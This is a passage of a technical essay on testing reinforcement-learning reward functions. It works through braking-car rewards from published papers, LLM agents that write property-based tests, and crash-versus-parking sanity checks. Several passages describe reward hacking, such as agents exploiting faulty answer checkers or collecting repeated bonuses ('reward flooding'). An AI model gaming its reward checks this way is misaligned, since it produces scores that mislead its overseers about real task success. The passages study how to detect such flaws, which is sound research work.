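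The two properties could not have caught some plausible mutants. A standard mutation replaces the condition in a conditional with a fixed "true" or "false". In the car's reward, this either makes the reward always −100 or removes the crash penalty. Either way, the reward no longer depends on position or speed, so both properties hold. If Stryker made these mutants, another test killed them.

The mutants of the problem definitions also leave out swapped arithmetic operators, the mistakes that a reward designer would worry about most. Stryker's *Supported mutators* lists changes such as turning `a + b` into `a - b`, but the Scala version that Varshosaz and colleagues used did not support them. For the learning algorithms, they used a script to swap operators instead, and the tests killed all six mutants that compiled. They did not do this for the problem definitions, so none of the car's 27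 mutants has a flipped plus or minus in the reward or the equations of motion.

The tests would certainly have caught some of those faults. If the car's speed is subtracted from its position instead of added, the car moves backwards and the printed test fails. The tests would miss a wrong sign on the braking term, which makes the position $p + v\delta - \tfrac{1}{2}a\delta^2$, if the program correctly ends the motion when the car stops. A car with speed 4 that brakes at 10 should stop after travelling 0.8, but with this fault it travels 2.4. It never moves backwards, its position is never negative and a standing car stays where it is, so all three published physics properties hold. The distance and speed properties hold too, even when the test compares starting states. To catch the fault, a test would need a further property, that harder braking never takes the car farther. The full suite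 may contain one, but we can't tell from the experiment.

Finally, a killed mutant means only that a test failed. Varshosaz and colleagues did not train agents on the mutants, so we cannot tell from the scores which faults would have led to a worse driver, or whether the 27 mutants that survived across the eight problems would have done any harm.

### Language models that propose properties

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, used a language model to come up with the missing properties. Their agent, a set of instructions for Claude Code, reads a piece of Python software, proposes properties, writes Hypothesis tests for them and runs the tests. When a test fails, the agent judges whether the fault lies in the software or in the test, and revises the test if necessary. It then writes a bug report for any failure it still attributes to the software.

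A run on 100 Python packages produced 984 bug reports. Two of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 50 from the four-fifths that the model had rated highest. They judged 56% of the sample to be valid bugs (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%) and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting. The two reviewers often disagreed at first, which suggests that "valid bug" is not a sharp category. Of the 21 reports that the model rated highest under a revised scheme, 18 were valid. The average cost was $5.56 per report.

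One of the confirmed bugs was in NumPy, where a function that samples from a distribution with no negative values sometimes returned negative numbers. The violated property is very similar to "the car's position never becomes negative".

In another package, the agent also tested whether a class with "Dict" in its name behaved like a dictionary. It didn't, but the maintainer had already explained that it was never meant to. Maaz and colleagues tried to limit such errors with a rule that the agent may only test properties claimed in the code, its documentation or its callers. This rule is awkward for reward functions, because a braking reward without comments contains no claim about distance. If the agent infers the designer's intention from the formula, it will treat a mistake in the formula as intended. If it relies on common sense instead, it may reject the reward for a car that is supposed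 to park close to a wall.

Newer models have made the approach more productive. Naziri and colleagues ran the same agent with two models from 2026 on ten large programs, including databases and compilers, and filed 180 bug reports. Forty-four duplicated other people's reports. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the remaining 136, rejected three, and not yet answered the rest. Seventy-eight percent of the tests checked a property stated in the documentation.

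*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many bugs agents miss, which a count of confirmed bugs can't show. It planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, chosen so that generic random inputs almost never trigger them. To find one, an agent has to work out a rule from the documentation and then write a generator that reaches the rare inputs where the rule breaks. When told to use Hypothesis, the agents found between 42% and 83% of the bugs, depending on the model. None of the libraries is a reward function, but the task resembles testing the narrow strip in front of the obstacle, because the tester has to generate the rare failing inputs as well as know the right property.

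### Testing machine-written rewards before training

Language models now also write reward functions, which makes a quick test before training more attractive. The checks used before training mostly test whether the code runs. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a model write rewards for small grid worlds in which an agent must, for example, fetch a key and open a door. They rejected a reward function before training if it had a syntax error or crashed on dummy inputs. They looked for semantic errors only after a trial run of 500 episodes. If the average reward was high but the agent rarely completed the task, the model received a warning and revised its code.

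The most common errors they found were misunderstandings of the task's interface and "reward flooding", in which the agent repeatedly collects small bonuses. A property-based test could check for flooding without training an agent. The property might be that an episode gives the key-pickup bonus at most once, and the generator would make up sequences of steps to test it.

Other systems also judge rewards by training agents with them. In Eureka, as the survey *No Free Checker* (2026) describes it, a language model writes several candidate rewards, and the system trains an agent with each and keeps the candidates whose agents do best on a separate measure of the task. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) lets the model invent that measure too, and reports that the average candidate fails, so finding a good one takes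 several runs. *RHyVE* (2026) compares candidates using short training runs from the same starting point, on the grounds that a reward may help an inexperienced agent but mislead a more competent one. Tests that compare two states cannot detect this change in a reward's effect.

Some pre-training checks for other kinds of reward replay existing behaviour. *CriticHack* (2026) checks robot rewards that come from a learned model that looks at images. It scores runs of the untrained robot and compares the average reward for handling the wrong object with the averages for success and for all runs. In nine studies, the rewards that this check flagged went on to produce more wrong-object runs than the true reward did, and the others did not. Seven of the nine predictions were made before training. The mutation experiment has no comparable evidence linking the faults it caught to later behaviour.

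Replay can also show that a reward is too strict. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) recommends running a language model's existing attempts at office-type tasks through the reward's rules before training. This check showed that the paper's own rules refused some legitimate actions, which accounted for 26 of the 71 training attempts that had succeeded but counted as violations.

Replay only covers what the untrained agent already does. If the braking car has never come near the obstacle, there are no crashes to score, but a generator can place a car at position 12.

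Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, generates such inputs deliberately. The rewards are programs that check a language model's answers, for example to arithmetic problems. Ray wrote a faulty and a stricter version of each checker and tested both on altered answers. The faulty arithmetic checker accepted 83% of the wrong answers, typically because the right number appeared somewhere in the text, while the strict one accepted none. A simple search for high-reward answers then reached an average reward of 0.97 with the faulty checker, but only 15% of its answers were correct by the strict one. When the search used the strict checker, the average reward was 0.76 and 76% of the answers were correct. Ray planted these faults and the search chose among fixed templates, so the results give little evidence of how common such faults are in practice. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026)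 applies the same idea to an existing set of programming tasks. Before training, it looks for solutions that pass the three or so original tests per task but fail a larger set of about a hundred.

Both use a second, stricter checker as the oracle. A newly written braking reward has no such checker, but it could be tested with comparisons like the distance property. None of the systems above that write reward code runs such comparisons, although 100 draws would need only 200 calls to the reward function, while Eureka does a full training run for every candidate. The property would have to come from a different source than the reward. If one model writes both from an ambiguous task description, both can contain the same misinterpretation, and the test will pass despite the error.

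## Published braking rewards that break the distance or speed property

The two-line reward of Varshosaz and colleagues satisfies both properties, but it only has to make a car stop. Rewards for more realistic tasks usually also discourage excessive caution, because a car that brakes for every pedestrian on the pavement is safe but useless. The terms that discourage caution often conflict with one or both properties.

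### A penalty for braking early

An early example comes from Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simulated car to brake for a pedestrian who may or may not cross the street. Every 0.1 seconds, the car either kept its speed or braked at 2.9, 5.9 or 9.8 m/s². Coming within 3 m of a crossing pedestrian counted as a collision. The reward was

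$$r = -(\alpha d^2 + \beta)\,\Delta v \;-\; (\eta v^2 + \lambda)\,\mathbf{1}(\text{collision}),$$

where $d$ is the distance to the pedestrian along the road, $\Delta v$ is the speed lost during the step, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise. The weights were $\alpha = 0.001$, $\beta = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 100$.

Full braking removes 0.98 m/s per step, which lowers the reward by 1.67 points when the pedestrian is 40 m away but by only 0.20 points at 10 m. If two cars have the same speed and brake equally hard, the one farther from the pedestrian therefore scores lower, which breaks the distance property. Chae and colleagues intended this because their car had to avoid collisions but also get out of the risky situation quickly. The first term encourages it to keep driving while the pedestrian is far away.

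Without discounting, a car that brakes fully from 60 km/h as soon as it detects the pedestrian, 83 m away, loses about 93 points in total. A car that hits the pedestrian at that speed loses about 103 points. If the car starts braking when the pedestrian is 20 m away, it loses only about 4 points and still stops in time.

The speed property holds because, for a given amount of braking, speed affects the reward only in a collision, where a faster impact gets a larger penalty. The penalty is 100.25 points at 5 m/s and 102.25 at 15 m/s. Chae and colleagues included this difference so that the car would slow down even when it could no longer avoid the collision. But reducing the impact speed from 15 to 14 m/s reduces the collision penalty by only 0.29 points, and the penalty for braking by 1 m/s is larger than that at any distance above about 14 m. The property only checks which of two rewards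 is larger, so passing it doesn't show that the difference is large enough to matter.

If the test compares starting states instead, the speed property fails too. Suppose two cars are 40 m away at 10 and 15 m/s, and both brake fully for one step. The faster car ends up half a metre closer, where the reward penalizes braking less, so it earns −1.55, more than the slower car's −1.59. Section 2's argument for comparing starting states requires both properties, so it doesn't apply here.

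The paper also defines the speed term as the difference between the current and the previous speed, which could lead to a sign error. If the term is read literally as current minus previous, it is negative during braking and turns the penalty into a bonus. Full braking would then earn +1.67 at 40 m and +0.20 at 10 m, so the car would learn to brake as early as possible. This faulty reward satisfies the distance property, so a designer who tested only that property would accept it and reject the intended reward. Testing that gentler braking never scores lower than harder braking would reveal the error.

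Breaking the distance property did not visibly harm the trained car's performance. Chae and colleagues varied how much time the car had left before reaching the pedestrian and simulated 10,000 drives for each value. There were no collisions at 1.5 seconds or more, the range used in training. The collision rate was 0.74% at 1.3 seconds, 19% at 1.1 seconds and 61% at 0.9 seconds. They attribute these crashes to starting speeds too high for even full braking to prevent a collision. The car never stopped unnecessarily for a pedestrian who stayed on the pavement. It also passed simulated versions of the pedestrian tests of Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, at speeds from 20 to 60 km/h.

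### A penalty for stopping early

Three years later, Dubey, Agrawal and Kasad (2020), in *Autonomous Braking and Throttle System*, adapted this reward for a car that can also accelerate. They used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The car starts 60 m from a stationary obstacle at 30 to 100 km/h, and coming within 5 m counts as a collision. With their weights filled in, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} -(0.01\,d^2 + 0.1)\,|u| - (0.01\,v^2 + 50) & \text{in a collision} \\ -(0.01\,d^2 + 15) & \text{if the car stops too early} \\ +0.5 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

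where $u$ is the amount of brake or throttle, at most 1 in size. The paper does not say at what distance a stop counts as too early.

This reward breaks both properties. If stopping at 30 m counts as too early, a car that stops there gets −24 and one that stops at 50 m gets −40, so the farther car scores lower. At 40 m, a stationary car gets −31 and a moving car gets +0.5 at any speed, so the slower car scores lower. As in the 2017 reward, this is mostly deliberate, because a car that stops far from an obstacle has failed at its task.

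But the squared distance creates a probably unintended problem. To give collisions the highest priority, Dubey and colleagues made the constant for a collision, 50, larger than the constant for an early stop, 15, but this ignores the distance term. Stopping more than about 59 m away brings a larger penalty than the mildest collision. This can't happen in their set-up, because even the slowest car starts at 60 m and needs a few metres to stop. If someone reused the reward with an obstacle 100 m away, a car that stopped 80 m short of it would lose 79 points, while one that crashed at 100 km/h would lose only about 58. Testing that every collision scores lower than every early stop would reveal this, provided the generator also draws distances above 59 m.

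The term copied from Chae and colleagues also no longer serves its original purpose. In the 2017 reward, it applied at every step and discouraged early braking. Here it applies only in a collision, when the car is at most 5 m away, and slightly penalises braking as the car hits the obstacle. It also violates the distance property again, this time with no apparent benefit, because a collision at 5 m scores up to 0.25 points lower than one at 0 m with the same speed and braking.

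The driving results give little evidence of whether these violations matter, because Dubey and colleagues report no collision rates. They show that the total reward per episode rose for about 700 of 2,000 training episodes and then levelled off, and they describe a single test drive, at an intersection, with a related reward. They attribute spikes in the training curve to episodes that start at 100 km/h, where they say even full braking cannot prevent a collision. But stopping from that speed in the available 55 m takes a deceleration of 7 m/s², well within the limits of the car that Chae and colleagues simulated, so some of those collisions may have been avoidable.

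### A bonus for speed near a pedestrian

A more recent reward contains a direct bonus for speed. Asodia, Sharifi and Fallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning*, trained a car in CARLA to approach a pedestrian crossing that another vehicle partly or fully hides. They add up three terms:

$$g_{saf} = -\frac{\zeta v^2}{d + \epsilon} - \eta\,\mathbf{1}(\text{collision}), \qquad g_{eff} = \lambda v, \qquad g_{smooth} = -\xi (v' - v)^2,$$

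$$R = \bar w_{saf}\, g_{saf} + \bar w_{eff}\, g_{eff} + g_{smooth}.$$

The safety term penalises speed $v$ near a pedestrian at distance $d$, with an extra penalty $\eta$ for hitting them. The efficiency term rewards speed, and the last term penalises abrupt changes from $v$ to the next step's speed $v'$. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. All three terms come from *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, in which Thornton, Lewis and colleagues computed a speed controller for a similar crossing and tried it on a real car on a closed course.

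The method for setting the weights $\bar w_{saf}$ and $\bar w_{eff}$ is new in 2026. A program applies six rules to the camera image. Three raise the safety weight, for example when a pedestrian is on the road straight ahead, and the other three raise the efficiency weight, for example when there is no crossing and the lane is empty.

#### Where the speed property stops holding

Take two cars at the same distance from the pedestrian that brake equally hard, with speeds $v_1 < v_2$ and the same weights. The smoothness terms cancel, and the faster car's advantage is

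$$R(v_2) - R(v_1) = (v_2 - v_1)\left[\bar w_{eff}\lambda - \bar w_{saf}\zeta\,\frac{v_1 + v_2}{d + \epsilon}\right].$$

The faster car scores higher whenever the bracket is positive, that is, whenever the average of the two speeds is below

$$v^* = \frac{\bar w_{eff}\,\lambda\,(d + \epsilon)}{2\,\bar w_{saf}\,\zeta}.$$

The speed property fails for exactly those pairs. Asodia and colleagues do not print the values of $\lambda$ and $\zeta$, so $v^*$ can't be calculated for their car. For illustration, set both to 1, set both weights to 1 and ignore $\epsilon$. Then $v^*$ is half the distance, or 10 m/s at 20 m:

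| Speed at 20 m | Safety term | Speed bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | −0.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 8 m/s | −3.2 | 8 | 4.8 |
| 10 m/s | −5.0 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 12 m/s | −7.2 | 12 | 4.8 |
| 16 m/s | −12.8 | 16 | 3.2 |

The distance property holds if the weights are the same for both cars, because the safety penalty shrinks with distance and the other terms do not depend on it.

The weights determine $v^*$. If no safety rule applies, $\bar w_{saf}$ is zero and driving faster always increases the reward. The rules as printed can also conflict. A pedestrian on the road ahead, with no crossing and no other vehicle in the lane, triggers both the first safety rule and the first efficiency rule, so the car still gets the speed bonus.

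#### The same formula with different weights

With all six rules, the best version of the car completed 95% to 99% of its test runs, depending on traffic and on how much of the crossing the other vehicle hid. It collided in the other 1% to 5%. When Asodia and colleagues removed two of the three safety rules and retrained the car, its collision rate rose to between 89% and 98%. When they also removed two of the three efficiency rules, the rate fell to between 6% and 21%.

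These results fit the formula, in which $v^*$ depends on the ratio of the two weights. Removing safety rules raises $v^*$, and removing efficiency rules lowers it again. All three versions break the speed property somewhere, so a pass-or-fail test would not have distinguished the car that almost always crashed from the one that rarely did.

### Time to collision and stopping distance

Some rewards satisfy both properties and still rank dangerous states above safe ones. A common example uses the *time to collision*, the time until the car reaches the obstacle if neither changes speed. For a stationary obstacle, this is $d/v$.

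*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes rewards with a penalty that starts when the time to collision drops below a threshold. In one version, the penalty is the inverse of that time, $v/d$. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also lists time-to-collision penalties among the safety terms in use. In *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025), the time-to-collision penalty reaches −1 as the time approaches zero, and the penalty for a collision is 50.

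In its simplest form, the reward is $-v/d$, the formula whose distance property took one line to prove earlier. The speed property holds too, because at equal distance a lower speed always raises the reward. But neither property compares cars that differ in both distance and speed:

| Distance | Speed | Time to collision | Reward $-v/d$ | Stopping distance at 8 m/s² | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
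| 20 m | 20 m/s | 1.0 s | −1.00 | 25.0 m | −5.0 m |
| 5 m | 5 m/s | 1.0 s | −1.00 | 1.6 m | 3.4 m |
| 22 m | 20 m/s | 1.1 s | −0.91 | 25.0 m | −3.0 m |

The first two cars get the same reward, although the first will hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s and the second can stop with room to spare. The third car, like the first, can't avoid a crash, yet it gets a higher reward than the second.

No single time-to-collision threshold suits all speeds, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A car at speed $v$ with deceleration $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2b)$ to stop, so it can stop in time only if its time to collision is at least $v/(2b)$. At 8 m/s², that is 1.25 seconds for a car at 20 m/s and 0.31 seconds for one at 5 m/s. Tests by Chae and colleagues also show the problem, since 61% of the cars with a time to collision of 0.9 seconds crashed and 39% did not.

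#### A property based on the distance left

A better property compares the distance a car would have left after stopping:

$$m(s) = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}, \qquad m(s_1) \ge m(s_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; R(s_1, a) \ge R(s_2, a).$$

The distance and speed properties are special cases of this because, all else equal, being farther away or slower increases $m$. The reward $-v/d$ fails because the car in the second row has more distance left than the car in the third but gets a lower reward.

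This property is too strict for some purposes. If two cars have the same distance left, it applies in both directions, so their rewards must be equal. With braking of 8 m/s², a car 28 m away at 20 m/s and a car 4 m away at 4 m/s would both stop with 3 m to spare. If the brakes deliver only 7 m/s², the fast car crashes and the slow one still stops easily, so a designer has good reason to give the fast car a lower reward.

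A weaker version avoids this. It only requires that a car that can still stop never scores lower than one that can't:

$$m(s_1) \ge 0 > m(s_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; R(s_1, a) \ge R(s_2, a).$$

The reward $-v/d$ fails this version too. The reward $-v^2/d$, the safety term from 2026 without its constants, satisfies it. A car can stop exactly when $v^2/d \le 2b$, so its reward is at least $-2b$ if it can stop and lower if it can't. This holds for any value of $b$, whether the road is wet or dry. For other rewards, the tester has to choose $b$ from what is known about the brakes and the road. If the car reacts with a delay, the tester also has to subtract the distance it covers in that time from $m$.

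#### When the car ahead is moving

If the obstacle is another moving car, the time to collision depends on the closing speed, the follower's speed minus the leader's. This can be negative, which is easy to overlook. Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025), in *How to Brake?*, use the penalty

$$-\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\text{TTC}}{\tau}\right), \qquad \text{TTC} = \frac{d - d_{safe}}{\text{closing speed}}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}},$$

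where $d_{safe}$ is a safety buffer and $\tau$ sets the time scale. Suppose the gap exceeds the buffer by 10 m and $\tau$ is 1 second. A follower that closes in at 5 m/s has a time to collision of 2 seconds and gets −0.12. If it is 5 m/s slower than the leader, the gap widens and there is no danger, but the formula gives a time of −2 seconds and a penalty of −0.88. The slower follower scores much lower, so this term violates the speed property.

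This looks like a mistake in the printed formula, and the program may well treat a widening gap separately. Anyone who implements the reward from that formula would find the problem by testing the speed property on this term alone, provided the generator includes followers slower than the car ahead.

### When a test fails

After a failed test, the designer has to decide whether the reward ranks the two states wrongly or the property is too broad. The 2017 reward penalizes braking more at 40 m than at 10 m, as Chae and colleagues intended, so the property is too broad. If the 2020 reward makes stopping at 80 m worse than crashing, the reward is wrong. For the 2026 reward, the answer depends on the weights.

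Designers should expect such conflicts. Abouelazm and colleagues found that most of the driving rewards they reviewed add up terms for safety, progress and comfort without a rule for what happens when these conflict. Apart from one manual list of checks, they found no framework for validating a reward.

If the property is too broad, the designer can sometimes test its opposite. Under the intended 2017 reward, if two cars brake equally hard at the same speed and neither collides, the farther one never earns more. The reward with the sign error breaks this rule. In other cases, a narrower property keeps the useful part of the original.

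#### Testing the safety term alone

If the program returns the terms of the reward separately, the designer can test the safety term by itself. The 2026 safety term satisfies both properties, and so does the 2017 collision term. If someone gets the sign of the constant 100 in the 2017 term wrong, hitting a pedestrian at 10 m/s earns +99 while a car 10 m away earns 0, so the distance test on this term fails. A distance test on the whole reward would also fail, but it already failed before the mistake, so its failure would not reveal the mistake.

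This test does not check the balance between the reward terms. One car crashed in about 90% of runs and another in at most 5%, although both had the same safety term.

#### Restricting the property to a danger zone

A designer may accept a reward that increases with speed on a clear road, but not when a collision is likely. Such a designer can apply the speed property only to dangerous states.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (Asodia, Dagda and colleagues, 2025) presents an earlier reward from the same research group, with such a division built in. The safety term counts only when a program flags the camera image as risky, and the speed bonus counts only when it does not. The speed property therefore holds whenever the flag is on and fails whenever it is off. In simulation, cars trained with the most reliable of three learning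 algorithms completed 91% to 100% of their runs. With another algorithm and the same reward, up to 58% of runs timed out.

Using the same flag as the test's precondition would be a mistake, because the test would then ignore every dangerous state that the flag misses. A person judged 1,315 images from real drives and marked 318 as unsafe, but the flag agreed on only 28.9% of these 318. It once missed a clearly visible pedestrian on the road, possibly because of the road markings under the pedestrian's feet. The person also overlooked a pedestrian behind a road sign whom the program had detected.

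A more independent definition uses stopping distance. The restricted speed property could cover only cars that can no longer stop at 8 m/s². At 10 m from a pedestrian, these are cars faster than 12.6 m/s. Here is the 2026 formula again with $\lambda = \zeta = 1$, a speed weight of 1 and two different safety weights:

| Safety weight | Reward at 14 m/s | Reward at 18 m/s | Restricted speed property at 10 m |
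|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.6 | −14.4 | Holds |
| 0.25 | 9.1 | 9.9 | Fails |

Both versions break the original speed property. The restricted property fails only for the version in which a car that is certain to hit the pedestrian gets a higher reward for going faster.

The result also depends on distance. The speed $v^*$ grows in proportion to the distance, while the highest speed from which a car can stop grows only with the square root of the distance. The restricted property therefore fails beyond 64 m with the higher safety weight and beyond 4 m with the lower one. The generator should cover the distances at which the car will meet pedestrians, and few beyond them.

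#### Choosing what to hold fixed

"Everything else equal" can be ambiguous when there are more than two vehicles. Wang and colleagues control the middle car of three while the other two brake as hard as they can. Their reward penalises small gaps both in front of and behind the middle car. If a test moves only the middle car back, the front gap grows but the rear gap shrinks. With a target gap of 8 m and a scale of 1 per metre, two gaps of 10 m give a distance penalty of 0.24, while a front gap of 16 m and a rear gap of 4 m give 0.98. The car correctly scores lower in the second case, even though it is farther from the car in front.

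To test the front gap alone, the generator has to move the last car back with the middle car so that the rear gap stays the same. Similarly, a test of the front closing speed has to slow both cars, because slowing only the middle car makes the last car approach it faster.

The closing speed must also stay fixed when the test varies a gap, because a larger gap at the start of a drive can lead to a harder collision. In one of the paper's scenarios, the middle car drives at 18 m/s and brakes at 7 m/s² after half a second. The last car drives at 20 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.8 seconds. If the middle car brakes fully without hitting the one in front, the equations of motion give these results:

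| Rear gap at the start | Speed difference at impact |
|---|---|
| 5 m | 4.8 m/s |
| 13 m | 6.2 m/s |
| More than about 17 m | No collision |

With the larger gap, the two speeds have more time to diverge before the cars meet. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, average harm, calculated from the square of the speed difference at impact, also rose with the total starting gap when the middle car braked fully. Their trained cars caused less harm on average at every gap tested. A distance property for this task should therefore compare gaps at one moment and at equal closing speeds, rather than require that a drive with a larger starting gap always end better.

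## Properties of whole drives, and eight checks on published driving rewards

Suppose a car gets 0 for every step that ends 5 m or more from an obstacle, −1 for every step that ends nearer, and −20 for a crash, which ends the episode. This reward satisfies the distance property, because it never falls as distance increases. It satisfies the speed property as an equality, because it does not depend on speed. It also satisfies the strict crash property from the braking car example, because −20 is lower than the reward for any step without a crash.

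Now put the car at a standstill 2 m from the obstacle, with no reverse gear. If it drives into the obstacle in the next step, its return is −20. If it waits for $n$ steps, its return is

$$-(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}) = -\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma},$$

or simply $-n$ without discounting. An undiscounted car therefore loses more by waiting than by crashing once it has to wait more than 20 steps. With discounting and no time limit, waiting costs $1/(1-\gamma)$, which exceeds 20 once $\gamma$ is above 0.95. At 0.99 it costs 100, five times as much as the crash.

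A car that starts 30 m away can avoid the problem by stopping at 5 m or more, where waiting has no penalty. Only a car that brakes a little too late encounters it, so a few test drives could easily miss the fault.

Comparing the rewards for two single steps cannot reveal this problem. Adding 1 to every reward gives the car +1 far away, 0 nearby and −19 for a crash. Every comparison between two steps comes out as before, but waiting now earns 0 and is better than crashing at any discount factor. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give the general rule that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policies unchanged if all possible drives from a state have the same length. Here a crash shortens the drive, so the constant can change which policy is best.

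A test for this fault has to compare returns. The property might be that crashing at once always has a lower return than waiting $n$ steps, for every $n$ up to the time limit. Without discounting, the two returns are equal at $n = 20$, so every draw of 20 or more exposes the fault. If the limit is 50 steps and the generator draws $n$ uniformly from 1 to 50, that is 62% of draws. The designer can fix the reward by making the crash penalty larger than 50 in this case, or larger than 100 if $\gamma = 0.99$ and there is no time limit.

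### Eight checks and their results

Driving rewards often subtract points for lack of progress, which can create the same trap. Abouelazm and colleagues explain that a car whose path is blocked may get a higher reward by crashing into the obstacle than by waiting behind it. They take the example from *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), which proposed eight "sanity checks" for reward functions and applied them to published work. The results below come from the 2023 journal version.

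Knox and colleagues, from Bosch, the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI, reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. These include every such paper they found at leading robotics or machine learning venues when they began, plus some from autonomous driving venues. They arbitrarily picked ten for closer study and asked the authors for missing details.

| Check | Sign of a problem | What the reviewer needs | Papers with the problem |
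|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The reward pays for a style of driving rather than an outcome | Judgement | 13 of 19, and 2 more arguably |
| Preference mismatch | The worse of two drives has the higher return | Agreement on which drive is worse, then arithmetic | 7 of 9 |
| Undesired risk tolerance | The reward favours driving at a crash rate people would reject | An acceptable crash rate, then arithmetic | 9 of 9 |
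| Learnable loopholes | A trained agent gains from bad behaviour | A trained agent and judgement | One mild case |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters has no effect on the reward | A list of outcomes and judgement | 10 of 10 |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | Judgement | No count given |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned the reward until the agent behaved well | The history of the design | 8 of 8 |
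| Incomplete description | The paper omits the discount factor, time step or similar details | The paper | 9 of 10 |

The totals differ because some checks need information that was not always available. The two arithmetic checks exclude one of the ten papers because collisions appeared impossible in its task, and eight research teams described how they had designed their reward. Knox and colleagues treat failing any of the first five checks as a fault in the reward and failing any of the last three as a warning. In the 2021 version, they treated missing attributes as only a warning.

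Every check requires some input besides the reward function. Preference mismatch and risk tolerance require the least, because a person supplies only one ranking or one number and a program can do the rest.

### Crashing, parking and arriving

The preference check requires returns to rank drives in the same order as people do. If $\tau_A \prec \tau_B$ means that people consider drive $\tau_A$ worse than drive $\tau_B$, and $G$ is the return, then

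$$\tau_A \prec \tau_B \iff G(\tau_A) < G(\tau_B).$$

Knox and colleagues chose two drives that anyone should find easy to rank. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. They summed each drive's rewards without discounting, using the trip lengths and speeds in the papers where possible and assuming a 1 km trip where a paper gave no length.

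Here are their results for two of the papers, with the return for a drive that arrives safely. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019) trained a car to drive through a roundabout, and Isele and colleagues (2018) trained one to cross an intersection.

| Drive | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives | 1225 | 0.8 |
| Stays parked | −50 | −1 |
| Crashes halfway | 601.5 | −10.1 |

At the roundabout, a car that crashes scores far higher than one that stays parked. Every tenth of a second, the car can earn up to 5 points for speed and loses 0.1 for elapsed time, which comes to 612.5 points over the 12.5 seconds before the crash. The collision subtracts 10 points and leaving the lane subtracts 1, so the car makes up for a collision with about two tenths of a second of driving. The parked car would score higher only if the collision penalty exceeded 661.5 points. On a longer route the penalty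 would have to be even larger, because the car collects more points before it crashes.

Another failing reward, by J. Wang and colleagues (2020), gives the car points for keeping its distance from other vehicles, in line with the distance property. On an empty road, this term adds 7.5 points per second. Driving half of a 1 km trip at 60 km/h takes 30 seconds and so earns 225 points, more than the penalty for four crashes at 50 points each.

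Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return than parking. One of the seven came from a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be held to real-world safety standards. They did not calculate returns for the nine papers outside the closer study but expected a similar proportion to fail.

All seven still give the highest return to the car that arrives, so an agent that always drives safely has no reason to crash. But they also score a car that crashes on every trip above one that stays parked. This wrong order matters when the agent can't drive safely, for instance early in training or in heavy snow.

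### The crash rate a reward tolerates

A reward can rank all three drives correctly and still encourage reckless driving. Suppose arriving gives 10, parking 0 and crashing −50, an example from Knox's slides. A car that arrives on nine trips out of ten and crashes on the tenth has an average return of

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-50) = 4,$$

so it does better than a car that stays parked. Most people would leave such a car in the garage.

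To measure this, Knox and colleagues calculate the *indifference point*, the share $p$ of successful trips at which driving and parking have the same average return:

$$G(\text{park}) = p\,G(\text{arrive}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}).$$

They convert $p$ into kilometres per collision. For every crash there are $p/(1-p)$ complete trips, plus the half trip that ends in the crash, so

$$\text{km per collision} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{trip length}.$$

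The intersection reward subtracts 0.01 every 0.2 seconds, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for reaching the other side. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway returns −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. A parked car loses 1 point before the 20-second time limit. This gives

$$p = \frac{-1 - (-10.1)}{0.8 - (-10.1)} = 0.835,$$

or about five successful crossings per crash. The crossing is about 20 m long, so the reward favours driving over parking as long as the car covers at least 0.11 km per collision.

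The other reward that passed the preference check comes from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds, and its figure is 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues estimate that even this means about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 have. The crash rate at a single intersection is not quite comparable with the rate on all roads, but the gap is large enough to allow for considerable error.

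A program should do this arithmetic to avoid errors like the one in the appendix, which gives the return for LeTS-Drive's crash as −515.71. That figure leaves out the part of the penalty that grows with the square of the speed. The stated formula gives about −2,342. The published indifference point matches the formula, so the conclusion stands.

#### How the time limit and the penalty change the result

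Rearranging the equation for $p$ shows what determines the tolerated crash rate:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G(\text{park}) - G(\text{crash})}{G(\text{arrive}) - G(\text{park})}.$$

A longer time limit increases the penalty for parking, which lowers this ratio. Isele and colleagues used a limit of 60 seconds when other vehicles blocked the view. With the same 4-second crossing, the parked car would lose 3 points, and the ratio would fall from about five successful crossings per crash to fewer than two. With a limit above 202 seconds, this reward too would rank a crash above parking. A designer who lengthens the time limit should therefore rerun the check, even if the reward function has not changed.

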